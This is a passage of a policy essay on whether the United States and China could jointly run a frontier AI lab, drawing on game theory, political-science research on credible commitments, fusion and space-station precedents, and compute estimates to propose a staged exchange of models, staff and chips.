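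Washington has been acting on this view. Three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. A joint lab would give DeepSeek's engineers the kind of access these rules are meant to prevent.

Chinese officials sound much more enthusiastic. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to "jointly develop and govern" AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He may only have meant that each country should develop AI responsibly, and he didn't propose a joint lab. Beijing can also easily sound cooperative while Washington is refusing, so a serious American offer would be a better test of its willingness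 to share control.

Beijing might turn down such an offer, in part because China's leaders may not think they are far behind. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind American ones on benchmarks in October, down from 15% early in the year. That probably understates the gap, because the leading American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. But Beijing's choice would depend more on what its leaders believe than on the true figure. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it was afraid of losing. If Chinese leaders thought they had a 50% chance of winning in the example above, racing would be worth 60 points to them too, and sharing would gain them nothing.

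Beijing also seems willing to go without American chips. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Bessent said in November that they had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He had an interest in making the export policy look harmless, and the licence terms may have put some buyers off. Still, if he is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on the United States later.

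This is a serious problem for a joint lab, because chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, badly wants more of them, but his government may care more about who could take them away. Beijing might find the offer more attractive if the chips were in China, where Washington couldn't switch them off as easily, but that would also make Washington very reluctant to send them.

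The example should also count Beijing's loss of control. If sole control of its lab were worth 25 points to Beijing, the value of sharing would fall to 35, below the 40 for racing. Beijing would then want to share only if it put the chance of disaster above 12.5%. That is still half of Washington's threshold, but Washington would lose some sovereignty too, and counting that would raise its threshold. The numbers are invented, and different ones could make Beijing the more reluctant side.

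Beijing is probably the more likely of the two governments to welcome a project that shares technology without closing Chinese labs. But both would have to want it, and neither has offered the other anything close to that. A frightening AI incident could change this quickly, especially if both governments concluded that they couldn't control such AI systems alone.

### Does state control make a lab harder to give away?

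If Beijing took more control of DeepSeek, it could order the lab into a joint project more easily but might become less willing to do so. Officials would start to see the lab as state property. They might give it military or intelligence work, which would make foreign inspectors unacceptable and give its staff knowledge of secrets unrelated to the project.

Officials would also have personal reasons for caution. China has strict rules on valuing state assets before a sale, and prosecutors can charge managers who sell them for too little for personal gain. Nobody knows what DeepSeek's unpublished methods are worth, so an official who approved their transfer to Americans could later be accused of giving them away. If the project succeeded, that official would probably get little credit.

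State investors bought only about 5% of DeepSeek in its second funding round, so it is not a state asset in the ordinary sense. But Beijing can want to keep hold of a company it doesn't own. It ordered Meta to give up Manus even though Manus's best-known Chinese backers were private.

Chinese state companies have shared ownership of businesses with foreign firms. In 1984 Volkswagen agreed to set up a carmaker in Shanghai with a Chinese state company, and each side took half. The Chinese side needed modern car technology, which Volkswagen had. Beijing might accept a similar deal for a state AI lab if it expected to learn more than it gave away.

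Beijing's willingness to share control of a lab probably depends more on what the lab can do than on who owns it. If DeepSeek trained a model that could break into American networks, Beijing would have a reason both to tighten its control of the lab and to refuse to share that control with foreigners. Tighter control and the refusal to share would then appear together even if neither caused the other. Letting DeepSeek publish such a model would still be very different from letting Americans help run the lab that made it.

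In one respect, Beijing might be more willing to share a lab that it controls closely. Manus's founders moved their company abroad, and Chinese leaders might worry that another private founder would use a joint lab to do the same. They would worry less about a state institute whose director they had chosen, because they could decide in advance what its staff would share.

Beijing might therefore offer a state institute such as Peng Cheng Lab before it offered DeepSeek. It could easily order the institute to join, and it would lose little if the project failed. But Peng Cheng Lab isn't among China's leading model developers, so the Americans would have little reason to give up a share of OpenAI or Anthropic in return.

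## Would a lab contributed by order stay contributed?

Beijing could probably order a lab out of a joint project as quickly as it had ordered the lab in. But an American president could also pull the United States out without asking anyone, and in fusion research the United States has been a less steady partner than China. Political scientists used to think democracies kept their promises better than autocracies. Later research suggests the least reliable governments are those where one leader dominates a ruling party, and China has been moving in that direction.

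### How a government would pull out

Suppose DeepSeek's training team has worked in a joint lab in Singapore for two years when Beijing decides to leave and tells the engineers to fly home. Most would go, because their families and future jobs are in China. They would take with them what they had learned about American training methods, and Beijing would keep its copy of the latest model. But it would lose the chips in Singapore and whatever the Americans discovered next.

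The Soviet Union once sent experts to China by order to help build up its industry and science, and it needed only another order to bring them back. Nikita Khrushchev recalled them in July 1960. By Beijing's count, 1,390 of them had left by the start of September, and Moscow had scrapped 257 joint scientific and technical projects.

Washington can also recall people. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule could force the Americans in a joint lab to leave within a week, although some researchers might give up their citizenship or go to court.

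A government could also leave without saying so. Beijing could keep its engineers in Singapore but tell them to save their best ideas for a lab at home. Washington would find this harder to hide. Peter Cowhey's 1993 comparison of Japan and the United States, *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, argues that a country's domestic politics affect how well foreigners can check that it is keeping an agreement. Congressional hearings and newspaper leaks would give Beijing a lot of evidence about whether the Americans were holding back.

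### A condition for staying

No court can force a great power to stay in a joint lab, so staying has to be worth more to it than leaving. Leeds (2000), in *Credible Commitments and International Cooperation*, used game theory to work out when agreements can enforce themselves in this way, and when extra terms can help by changing what each party stands to gain. A much simpler model is enough to show what matters for a lab. A party stays if

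*v*/(1 − *d*) + *c* ≥ *g*

Here *v* is the benefit the party gets from the project in each period, such as a year, and *d* is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one, a number between 0 and 1. The domestic harm to the party from reversing course is *c*, which might include angry investors or a leader's embarrassment. The gain from leaving with everything it has learned is *g*.

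The first term is the total value of staying. The party gets *v* this year, values next year's benefit at *d* times *v*, the following year's at *d*² times *v*, and so on, which adds up to *v*/(1 − *d*). If it leaves, it gets *g* but loses *c*.

Suppose *v* is 10 and *d* is 0.8, so the future benefits are worth 50. If *g* is 60, a party with a domestic cost of 5 leaves, because 55 is less than 60, while a party with a domestic cost of 20 stays, because 70 is more than 60. If *g* falls to 30, both stay regardless of their domestic costs.

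Patience can matter as much as domestic cost. With *g* back at 60, the party with a cost of 5 would stay if *d* rose from 0.8 to 0.82, and the other party would leave if *d* fell below 0.75. This is worrying for AI, because a government that thinks the next two years will decide everything puts little weight on the years after that.

The gain from leaving would also change over time. A joint lab might run smoothly for three years while *g* was 30, then discover a much cheaper way to train models. If that discovery doubled *g*, the party with the lower domestic cost would leave just when the lab was most successful. Three years of cooperation would therefore be weak evidence that both parties would stay for a fourth.

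People who expect democracies to be better partners mostly assume that democracies have a higher *c*. A president who breaks a promise may have to answer to voters, courts and Congress, while an autocrat may not have to answer to anyone.

### Do leaders who face punishment keep their word?

The best-known evidence for a democratic advantage comes from government debt. *The Democratic Advantage* (Schultz and Weingast 2003) argues that a government can borrow more cheaply if its lenders can punish it for defaulting. Parliaments give lenders a way to do that, while a king can default on his own authority. The paper applies this theory to two long rivalries, between Britain and France from the late 17th century to 1815 and between the United States and the Soviet Union. In both, the more constrained government had better access to credit and could keep competing longer.

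Two winners are a small sample, and they had other advantages too. Kalyanpur describes a test of the idea on developing countries by the political scientist Sebastian Saiegh, who found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts and didn't systematically pay lower interest rates. Saiegh later co-wrote a reanalysis that also counted countries unable to sell bonds, and it did find an advantage for democracies.

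Even if Schultz and Weingast are right about debt, their mechanism might not protect a joint lab. It works when the people who lose from a broken promise have political power in the country that breaks it, as British bondholders did through their seats in Parliament. If Washington left a joint lab, the main loser would be Beijing, which has no votes in Congress.

*Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) models cooperation as a game in which leaders differ in how well they can bind themselves and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. In this model, two democracies or two autocracies cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. Leeds tested this prediction on COPDAB, a database of friendly and hostile events between countries from 1948 to 1978, and the results fit the prediction.

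This is discouraging for a joint US–China lab, which would be a mixed pair. One plausible reason is that the democracy fears being stuck with a deal that the autocracy can drop. But the data come from the Cold War, when many mixed pairs were on opposite sides, so the study may partly have measured the effect of alliances. *What Drives International Cooperation?*, which used more recent evidence from World Trade Organization negotiations, found instead that democracies were more cooperative with each other and with various autocracies, but only when they traded a lot. The United States and China do trade a lot, though very little of that trade is in frontier AI.

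In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that some autocrats, like democratic leaders, can lose their jobs, so much of the older research was wrong to treat autocracies as a single group. When a leader makes a public threat and backs down, people at home may punish the leader. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost, and the risk of it makes the threat more believable. The audience can be a leader's colleagues rather than voters. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after making sure that the secret police were on their side.

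Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a country's threats are believable, its target should be less likely to respond with military action. After allowing for factors such as military power and distance, she estimated that targets responded this way about 27% of the time to both democracies and single-party regimes. The rate was 44% for new democracies and 48% for personalist regimes, in which the leader controls the security services and decides who gets high office.

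The main objection is that countries don't get into disputes at random. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) point out that democracies rarely fight over territory, the issue most likely to lead to war, so their leaders can choose when to make a public stand. Tests that ignore this are likely to be biased. Kaire's *Redefining elite influence in non-democracies* raises a different problem. Powerful officials may share power with a dictator and still fail to restrain him because they disagree about when or how to do it.

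Weeks also measured whether foreigners believed threats, not whether governments kept promises. Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him, and eventually did, but he stayed in power for four years after breaking a promise to China by recalling the experts.

Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez applied a similar idea to cooperation in 2014, using a database of millions of events that software had coded from Reuters news reports between 1990 and 2004. They found that single-party regimes, whose leaders tend to be more accountable and less free to change policy suddenly, cooperated more than personalist and military ones. But a database like this counts friendly acts, such as visits and agreements, and a country can do many of these before leaving a project. Autocracies may also cooperate for reasons that would not help a joint lab. Cottiero and Haggard (2021) cite the study as evidence that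 authoritarian governments act together, and describe how these governments can use regional organisations to hold back democracy and keep each other in power.

*Can You Trust a Dictator* (Chyzh 2014), the study closest to the question, examined both whether states sign treaties and whether they comply with them. Most kinds of autocracy differed little or not at all from democracies. The exception was bossism, Chyzh's term for a party-based regime dominated by one person. These regimes were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. A negotiator with Beijing would worry about this combination of easy entry and weak commitment.

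Chyzh also found that governments of every kind were more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, and then less likely to comply with it. If Washington expected Beijing to leave a joint lab, it might hold back its own best methods, which would make the project less valuable to China and a Chinese exit more likely.

So a lot depends on whether China is still a single-party regime in the sense these studies used. Until about 2012 its leaders shared power and handed it over on a fairly regular schedule. Since then Xi Jinping has ended the two-term limit on the presidency and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. In October 2025 the party expelled nine generals, including one of the two vice-chairmen of its military commission. Promotion to the top now seems to depend heavily on Xi's favour, one of the signs Weeks used to identify a personalist regime. China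 still has a working party organisation in every county, so Xi probably fits Chyzh's description of a boss better than that of a lone dictator. But none of the four older studies has data on Xi's China, and Chyzh's results are averages across many smaller countries.

### The American record

If democracies had a reliably higher *c*, they should leave international bodies less often. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from 1816 to 2023. Democracies belonged to more organisations over the whole period, but the link held mainly during two waves of democratisation, in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s. It generally disappeared after 2000. Outside those waves, more democratic states were usually no more or less likely than others to join or leave an organisation.

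Governments rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. Governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's education and science body, twice and returned twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. A joint AI lab could not easily survive members leaving and returning, because a rival that left could spend its years away using everything it had learned in the lab.

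The same research gives reasons to worry about Washington in particular. Countries are more likely to leave when their power is declining relative to others', since they expect to have less bargaining strength later, while rising countries have a reason to wait. If a joint lab helped China catch up, the United States would be the member in relative decline. The consequences may not stop it from leaving. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), a book by the same researchers, found that countries leaving economic organisations suffered only limited material losses on average, though their policy brief finds that leaving harms a country's reputation as a partner.

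American conduct in ITER, the fusion project in France, is the closest precedent for a joint lab. The United States helped launch the project in the 1980s. In 1998, when the project was expected to cost about $10 billion, Congress ended American participation. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. President George W. Bush brought the United States back into the negotiations in January 2003. For the 2008 budget year, Congress gave the project $10.7 million of the $160 million the administration had requested, so the United States was still a member but could not pay its share. Britain, which took part through the European Union, left with Brexit and decided in 2023 not to return. China and Russia have stayed since the founding agreement of 2006.

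Japan, South Korea and India have also stayed in ITER, so this doesn't prove that autocracies are steadier. *g* was also very low for everyone, because useful fusion power was still decades away. But ITER does show that Congress can abandon a project when *v* looks small and few voters would notice.

The space station was nearly cancelled too. On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to end its funding by 216 votes to 215. Europe, Japan and Canada had been planning their own parts of the station for years, and one switched vote could have left them with nothing to attach those parts to. The next day the House voted 280–150 to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that had attracted very little foreign money. Congress cancelled the project that October.

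That autumn the Clinton administration brought Russia into the station. In June 1994 the House voted on the amendment again and rejected it by 278 to 155. Russia was not the only reason, since NASA had also redesigned the station to cut its cost and the White House lobbied hard. But members who didn't care about space now had a foreign policy reason to keep the station, since it gave Russian rocket engineers peaceful work. Contracts in many states helped too. Leaving had become harder politically because more Americans had something to lose.

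*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the International Space Station and ITER as cases of rivals pooling expertise and resources. The station also shows how a project's design can keep an unreliable partner from leaving. In July 2022, five months after invading Ukraine, Russia said it would leave after 2024, but by April 2023 it had agreed to stay until 2028. Russia's part of the station depends on American solar panels for much of its power, and the Americans rely on Russian engines to keep the station in orbit, so neither country could take its half and have a working station. With an AI model, each side can take home a complete copy of the weights.

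Congress at least has to vote on budgets, but presidents can withdraw from most treaties without its approval. In 1978 Jimmy Carter announced the end of a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress without deciding whether he had the power to end it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2020 Donald Trump withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, although the law required him to notify Congress 120 days before announcing the withdrawal. In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies.

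*Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020), a review of this research, concludes that autocrats can create constraints on themselves and democratic leaders can escape theirs, but not with equal ease or risk. That seems right for a joint lab. A president who left one might face lawsuits from companies and hostile hearings in Congress. Still, the June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, which shows how quickly an administration can change its mind.

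The condition describes a single decision-maker, but elections replace presidents, and each new one would bring different values of *v* and *c*. If each new president had a one in three chance of wanting to leave and could do so freely, the project would have about a 30% chance of surviving three changes of president. An autocracy changes leaders less often, but its next leader is harder to predict.

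For a lab shared with a rival, *c* could even be negative. Many American voters might cheer a president who stopped sharing AI with China, and Chinese nationalists might cheer Xi for bringing the engineers home. If leaving were worth 10 points at home, a party with future benefits of 50 would leave whenever *g* was above 40.

### What would make it costly for Xi to leave?

Xi could make it harder for China to withdraw by personally endorsing the project. Officials would be slow to suggest leaving a lab he had opened himself, and a reversal would suggest he had misjudged the Americans. But he has dropped his own policies before. The party praised his zero-Covid policy at its congress in October 2022, and the government abandoned most of it on 7 December. Nobody in the leadership visibly punished him for it. He could also blame Washington if a joint lab failed, and many people in China would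 believe him.

A commitment in the party's programme would probably be stronger. The party wrote the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's scheme for building infrastructure abroad, into its constitution in 2017. Beijing has since cut back many of the loans but never cancelled the scheme. A joint lab could get similar protection, though it might continue formally after Beijing had stopped sending good people.

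Elite interests might do more than symbols to keep Beijing in the project. If Tencent sold services built on the joint model and Shenzhen had a data centre running it, both would lose money if Beijing left. The science ministry might lose part of its budget. They couldn't vote Xi out, but they could tell him what they would lose and slow the withdrawal. Kaire's argument applies here, because Huawei or the security services might want Beijing to leave, and a leader can easily ignore a divided elite. It would help if the people who could influence Xi also gained from the project.

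Xi's age also affects whether a contribution would last. *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation*, a study of investment treaties from 1971 to 2009, found that autocracies expecting to last were more willing to trade some freedom of action for foreign investment. Those with short horizons needed that freedom to stay in power. The party expects to rule for decades, which suggests a high *d*. But Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, so an American negotiator can't assume that the next leader would feel bound by Xi's promise.

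### The price of a fast start

In both China and the United States, easy entry and weak commitment go together mostly because of how the government joins. Xi could order DeepSeek to join, and a US president could announce an American lab's participation at the White House if the company agreed. Either could happen within days, but hardly anyone would have a stake in the project yet, so it would be easy to leave the next month.

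Joining through Congress would be much slower. A law that provided several years of funding and work for laboratories in many states might take a year or more to pass. Congress could also bar the president from withdrawing without its approval, as it did for NATO in 2023, although no court has tested that law. The long debate would give companies, states and committee chairs reasons to defend the project later. A British government with a large majority could pass such a law in a day, as one did for British Steel, but its successor could repeal it almost as quickly.

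China could take the slow route too, by letting ministries, provinces and companies bargain over the project before it began. But Beijing would then lose much of the speed that made it look like the easier contributor. Without that bargaining, the project would depend largely on Xi's continued support.

How much this matters depends on what a country contributes. A single order would be enough to contribute DeepSeek's weights, because Beijing could not take back a copy once it had handed it over. But engineers can leave at any time, and a government can cut off chips on its own territory, so for those parts of a lab a partner would need Beijing to keep choosing the project every year. The partner would be safer handing over its own secrets in stages than relying on *c* in either country.

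## How can negotiators make the two sides' contributions equal?

Negotiators probably can't make the two contributions equal by any single measure. If each country gave one leading lab, the United States would hand over more, but if each gave the same amount of computing power, China would make the bigger sacrifice. A more promising approach would be to swap similar parts of a lab in small steps and check each one before taking the next. Both sides would have to move at the same pace, but American negotiators who thought Beijing could contribute anything overnight would be tempted to ask it to go first.

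### Why Beijing's reputation weakens its bargaining position

A negotiator can get a better deal by being visibly unable to accept a worse one. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with someone else that will cost him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price is now a bad deal for him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

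A legislature can limit what a government can agree to in the same way. In the 1970s, American officials repeatedly told Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept any new canal treaty. Putnam (1988) gives this example in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreigners and also with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that the people at home would accept. A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but any deal reached will probably be better for that country.

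Suppose the two governments are dividing the cost of a joint lab, and Congress and China's leaders would each accept a share of up to 60% for their own country. The American share could then be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If Congress lowered its limit to 50%, Beijing could no longer push the American share above half. If Congress lowered it to 35%, no deal would be possible, because China would have to pay at least 65%.

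Washington can cite Congress, the courts and companies' shareholders as reasons to refuse a request. Beijing has a harder time doing this, because Americans who believe that Xi Jinping can order anything will treat every refusal as his choice. Putnam noticed the same problem with dictatorships in general. The belief that China can easily contribute a lab therefore weakens China's bargaining position, whether or not it is true.

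The belief that Beijing can easily contribute its labs could also lead negotiators to undervalue China's contribution. An American negotiator might think that Beijing could contribute DeepSeek simply by ordering it to join, and give China no credit for the researchers it would lose or the founders it would frighten.

The American side might then ask China to move first, saying that Congress needs a year to vote on the money and that Beijing should send DeepSeek's unpublished methods in the meantime to show good faith. Beijing could not take those methods back if Congress voted no. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks a promise because it can't get approval at home. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a rule that raised duties on some imported chemicals, but Congress didn't approve it.

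Moving first has sometimes worked. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise. Putnam found that the Germans and Japanese irreversibly did their part more than six months before Carter acted, and he still kept his promise. But West Germany and Japan were close allies of the United States, and neither had given it anything it could use against them. Beijing would take a much bigger risk by sharing DeepSeek's methods first.

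Beijing would more likely claim to face constraints of its own, and some of them would be real. Several ministries would have to approve the transfer, and engineers could hold back what they know. Putnam points out that ratification doesn't have to be democratic. For example, Japan's military had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. But Beijing would have difficulty proving that such constraints exist, because foreigners can't watch two Chinese ministries argue the way they can watch a Senate vote.

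Public anger is one constraint China can show foreigners. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that Beijing sometimes allows nationalist protests partly to show that it can't back down. It let students demonstrate after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but stopped them from protesting after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. But stirring up anger at Americans would be a poor way to prepare for a joint lab with them.

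The United States is also less constrained than its negotiators might claim. Chinese diplomats know that the Commerce Department took two frontier models offline within hours in June 2026, and that it can license exports without a vote. They could ask the president to reach an understanding with Congress before talks begin. After the chemicals episode, a 1974 law guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on trade deals. A similar law for a joint lab would assure Beijing that senators couldn't rewrite the terms, although they could still reject them.

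### What would count as equal?

The simplest rule is that each side contributes one lab. The United States would then hand over more, because its labs have better models and more chips. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If the chips came with the labs, the American side would supply almost four-fifths of the joint lab's compute.

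The gap would probably be wider if the Chinese lab were DeepSeek. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which accompanied its 2025 scenario, estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. These figures are old, but they show that the size of the gap depends heavily on which lab each side contributes.

Requiring both sides to contribute equal compute would put the heavier burden on China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

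Cottier and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, worked this out largely from satellite images. They counted the cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. The result is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

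If each country contributed 81,000 H100-equivalents, China would have to give up all of Horinger or a similar site, while the United States could contribute a small part of one site. An American negotiator would therefore prefer that each side contribute the same amount of compute, and a Chinese negotiator would prefer that each contribute one lab.

Part of the disagreement is over whether to compare what each country hands over or what it has left. Parrack puts America's national lead in compute at about 9 to 1, much larger than the gap between individual labs. If both of his figures are right, a leading Chinese lab has about 2.6 times as large a share of its country's compute as an American one has. If each country contributed one lab, the United States would therefore give more chips, but China would give a larger share of its chips. The United States would still give a larger share of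 its leading labs, because it has three and China has five.

Negotiators could ask each country for the same share of its national capacity. If both gave 10% and the United States had nine times as many chips as China, it would supply nine-tenths of the total. If the two then split the chips equally, as Goldstein and Salib propose for the compute that runs models, China would get five times what it put in, and the United States would get a little over half of what it put in. Congress might well object, although Beijing could reply that the Chinese methods were worth the difference.

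This rule would also require the two governments to agree on how much compute China has. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, puts the American lead at roughly 7 to 1, not 9 to 1. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its chips unless it requires sellers and cloud companies to identify their customers. Beijing would have a reason to understate its total, since a lower figure would reduce its required contribution and reveal less about chips that American export rules forbid.

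Any ratio the negotiators agreed on would soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. In another analysis, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but expects its lead in computing per gigabyte of that memory to grow. Policy could also change the ratio. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Washington and the American labs moved in November to stop Chinese companies from smuggling Nvidia chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models.

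Sending equal numbers of staff wouldn't necessarily make the contributions equal, though staff would be much easier to count. DeepSeek has only a few hundred employees and OpenAI has thousands, so sending 100 researchers each would damage DeepSeek far more. A headcount also doesn't measure quality, and DeepSeek's 30 most experienced researchers are probably worth more to a joint lab than 100 recent hires.

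Governments probably care most about how much capability they give up at home. China might lose little if DeepSeek left for the joint project, because Moonshot and Alibaba would carry on. Under a ban on all other frontier work, the United States would give up a lead that Wang puts at six to nine months, and China would give up its chance of overtaking. Nobody can measure these losses directly, and each government would exaggerate its own.

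Schelling suggests that when people can't observe what they care about, they can base the bargain on something related that they can observe. For example, an employer who can't see how hard a salesman works can pay him a commission on sales. Similarly, the two governments could count the compute that each diverts from frontier training at home. This would be a crude measure of lost capability, but inspectors could check it.

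Negotiators could also set a separate rule for matching each part of a lab. Each country could contribute one model of similar rank, an agreed number of researchers and the same share of its national compute. Each government could then tell its public that the exchange was fair, even though the totals would never match exactly.

### How other projects have shared the burden

The members of ITER, the fusion reactor in France, accepted unequal shares. The European Union pays for five-elevenths of the construction, and each of the other six members pays for one-eleventh. The EU pays more partly because it hosts the reactor, which brings it jobs and contracts.

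Members contribute mostly parts, such as magnets and sections of the reactor vessel. The agreement gives each part a fixed value in a special unit of account. A member gets that much credit whatever the part costs to make, so it pays for any overruns itself. Several members make the same kinds of parts because they all want to learn how to make them.

A joint AI lab could adopt a similar list that assigns points to a model, a thousand chips or a year of a senior researcher's time. This would work well for chips but badly for researchers, because engineers can't measure what a researcher knows the way they can measure a magnet when it arrives. In 2022 ITER announced defects in parts that members had delivered, including vessel sections whose edges didn't match the design closely enough to weld. A researcher who left out one important setting could do similar damage without anyone finding out.

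Intelsat, the satellite organisation, took contributions in money, which made them easier to compare. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat had 61% of the investment and the votes. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each country's investment to its use of the satellites and capped each member's share of the votes at 40%. The American share fell as other countries used the system more.

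Under this rule, shares changed automatically, so members didn't have to renegotiate them, and countries paid for what they got. A joint lab could copy both advantages. But Americans controlled Intelsat under its early design, so the Soviet Union had little reason to join and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an international AI project for Forethought, modeled on Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and the other founding members would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, including ones that didn't join but agreed not to train frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. The project would hire AI companies as contractors, so negotiators wouldn't have to compare labs.

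China could join only as an ordinary member, though MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier for Beijing to accept. Even if Beijing bought the entire 23%, the United States could still win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so China couldn't block one without help.

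The plan would protect the founders against an American takeover of the project, but it wouldn't give China the same protection. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could switch the data centres off. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights. China would have neither a switch nor part of the weights, yet it would have to stop its own largest training runs unless the project approved them.

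Beijing probably wouldn't see that as equal. MacAskill gave the United States a majority because he thought it would otherwise refuse to join, and he expected many details of his proposal to be wrong. If Washington badly wanted China to take part, the simplest change would be to give Beijing a switch and part of the weights, but no more votes. Beijing could then stop the project from turning against China but couldn't run it.

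### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek and a willing American lab agree to combine their work at a new site in Singapore. The table gives invented scores from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). A high score for taking a contribution back is bad for the other side, because the contribution is less likely to last.

| Part of the contribution | Delivery: US | Delivery: China | Checking: US | Checking: China | Taking back: US | Taking back: China |
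|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Code and written methods | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff who volunteer | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compute on home territory | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Shares in the lab | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on rival work at home | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

China scores higher than the United States for delivery in four rows, but in two of them, shares and the ban, it could also reverse its contribution more easily. Its advantage therefore matters most for weights and written methods, which neither country can take back. However, Beijing would be least willing to hand those over first.

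The United States scores slightly higher on how easily its contribution can be checked, because its companies, courts and newspapers reveal more. This would make an American contribution more valuable to Beijing than an identical Chinese one would be to Washington. China could compensate by accepting more inspections, which might suit it better than sending more chips.

Suppose each full contribution is worth 100 points to the other side. If China sent everything at once and the Americans left without sending anything, China would lose all 100. Schelling's solution is to divide a large exchange into small ones, so that each side can test the other's good faith while risking little. The two governments could do this in three stages, worth 10, 30 and 60 points.

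In the first stage, which might last six months, each lab sends ten volunteers and the weights of an older model, along with the code and records from its training. Both countries send a small number of chips to Singapore. The joint team then tries to retrain each model from its records. If a run fails for reasons the records don't explain, the people who trained the original model have to help.

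A new model that performs as well as the original would be good evidence that the lab had handed over everything essential about the original, so this is a much better test than counting files or checking attendance. The stage is worth only 10 points because a match would not show that the lab had revealed its newest methods.

The second stage starts only after both governments accept the results. Each lab sends 50 named researchers and the methods behind its best public model, and each country contributes 1% of its national compute. The United States would supply about nine times as much computing power as China. Both governments also begin reporting their large data centres and training runs to joint inspectors.

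To pass, the joint team has to train a model at least as good as either lab's best public model. If the model isn't good enough, the inspectors look for the cause before either side contributes more. They also compare the reports with satellite images and electricity use.

The third stage covers unreleased models, the most valuable methods and a ban on comparable work at home. Together these are worth sixty points, which is too much to risk in one step, so the parties divide them into twelve monthly exchanges of five points each. In each exchange, they load both contributions onto computers that need a key from each government, and unlock them together once the inspectors have tested both, so neither side has to go first. A party that leaves halfway through gains at most a small lead.

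Cheating would become more tempting near the end of the exchange, because a country about to receive the last instalment would have no later one to lose. The exchange should therefore have no fixed last step. Each new generation of models would need new methods and chips from both countries, so both would still have a reason to stay.

### Terms that fit what each government can do

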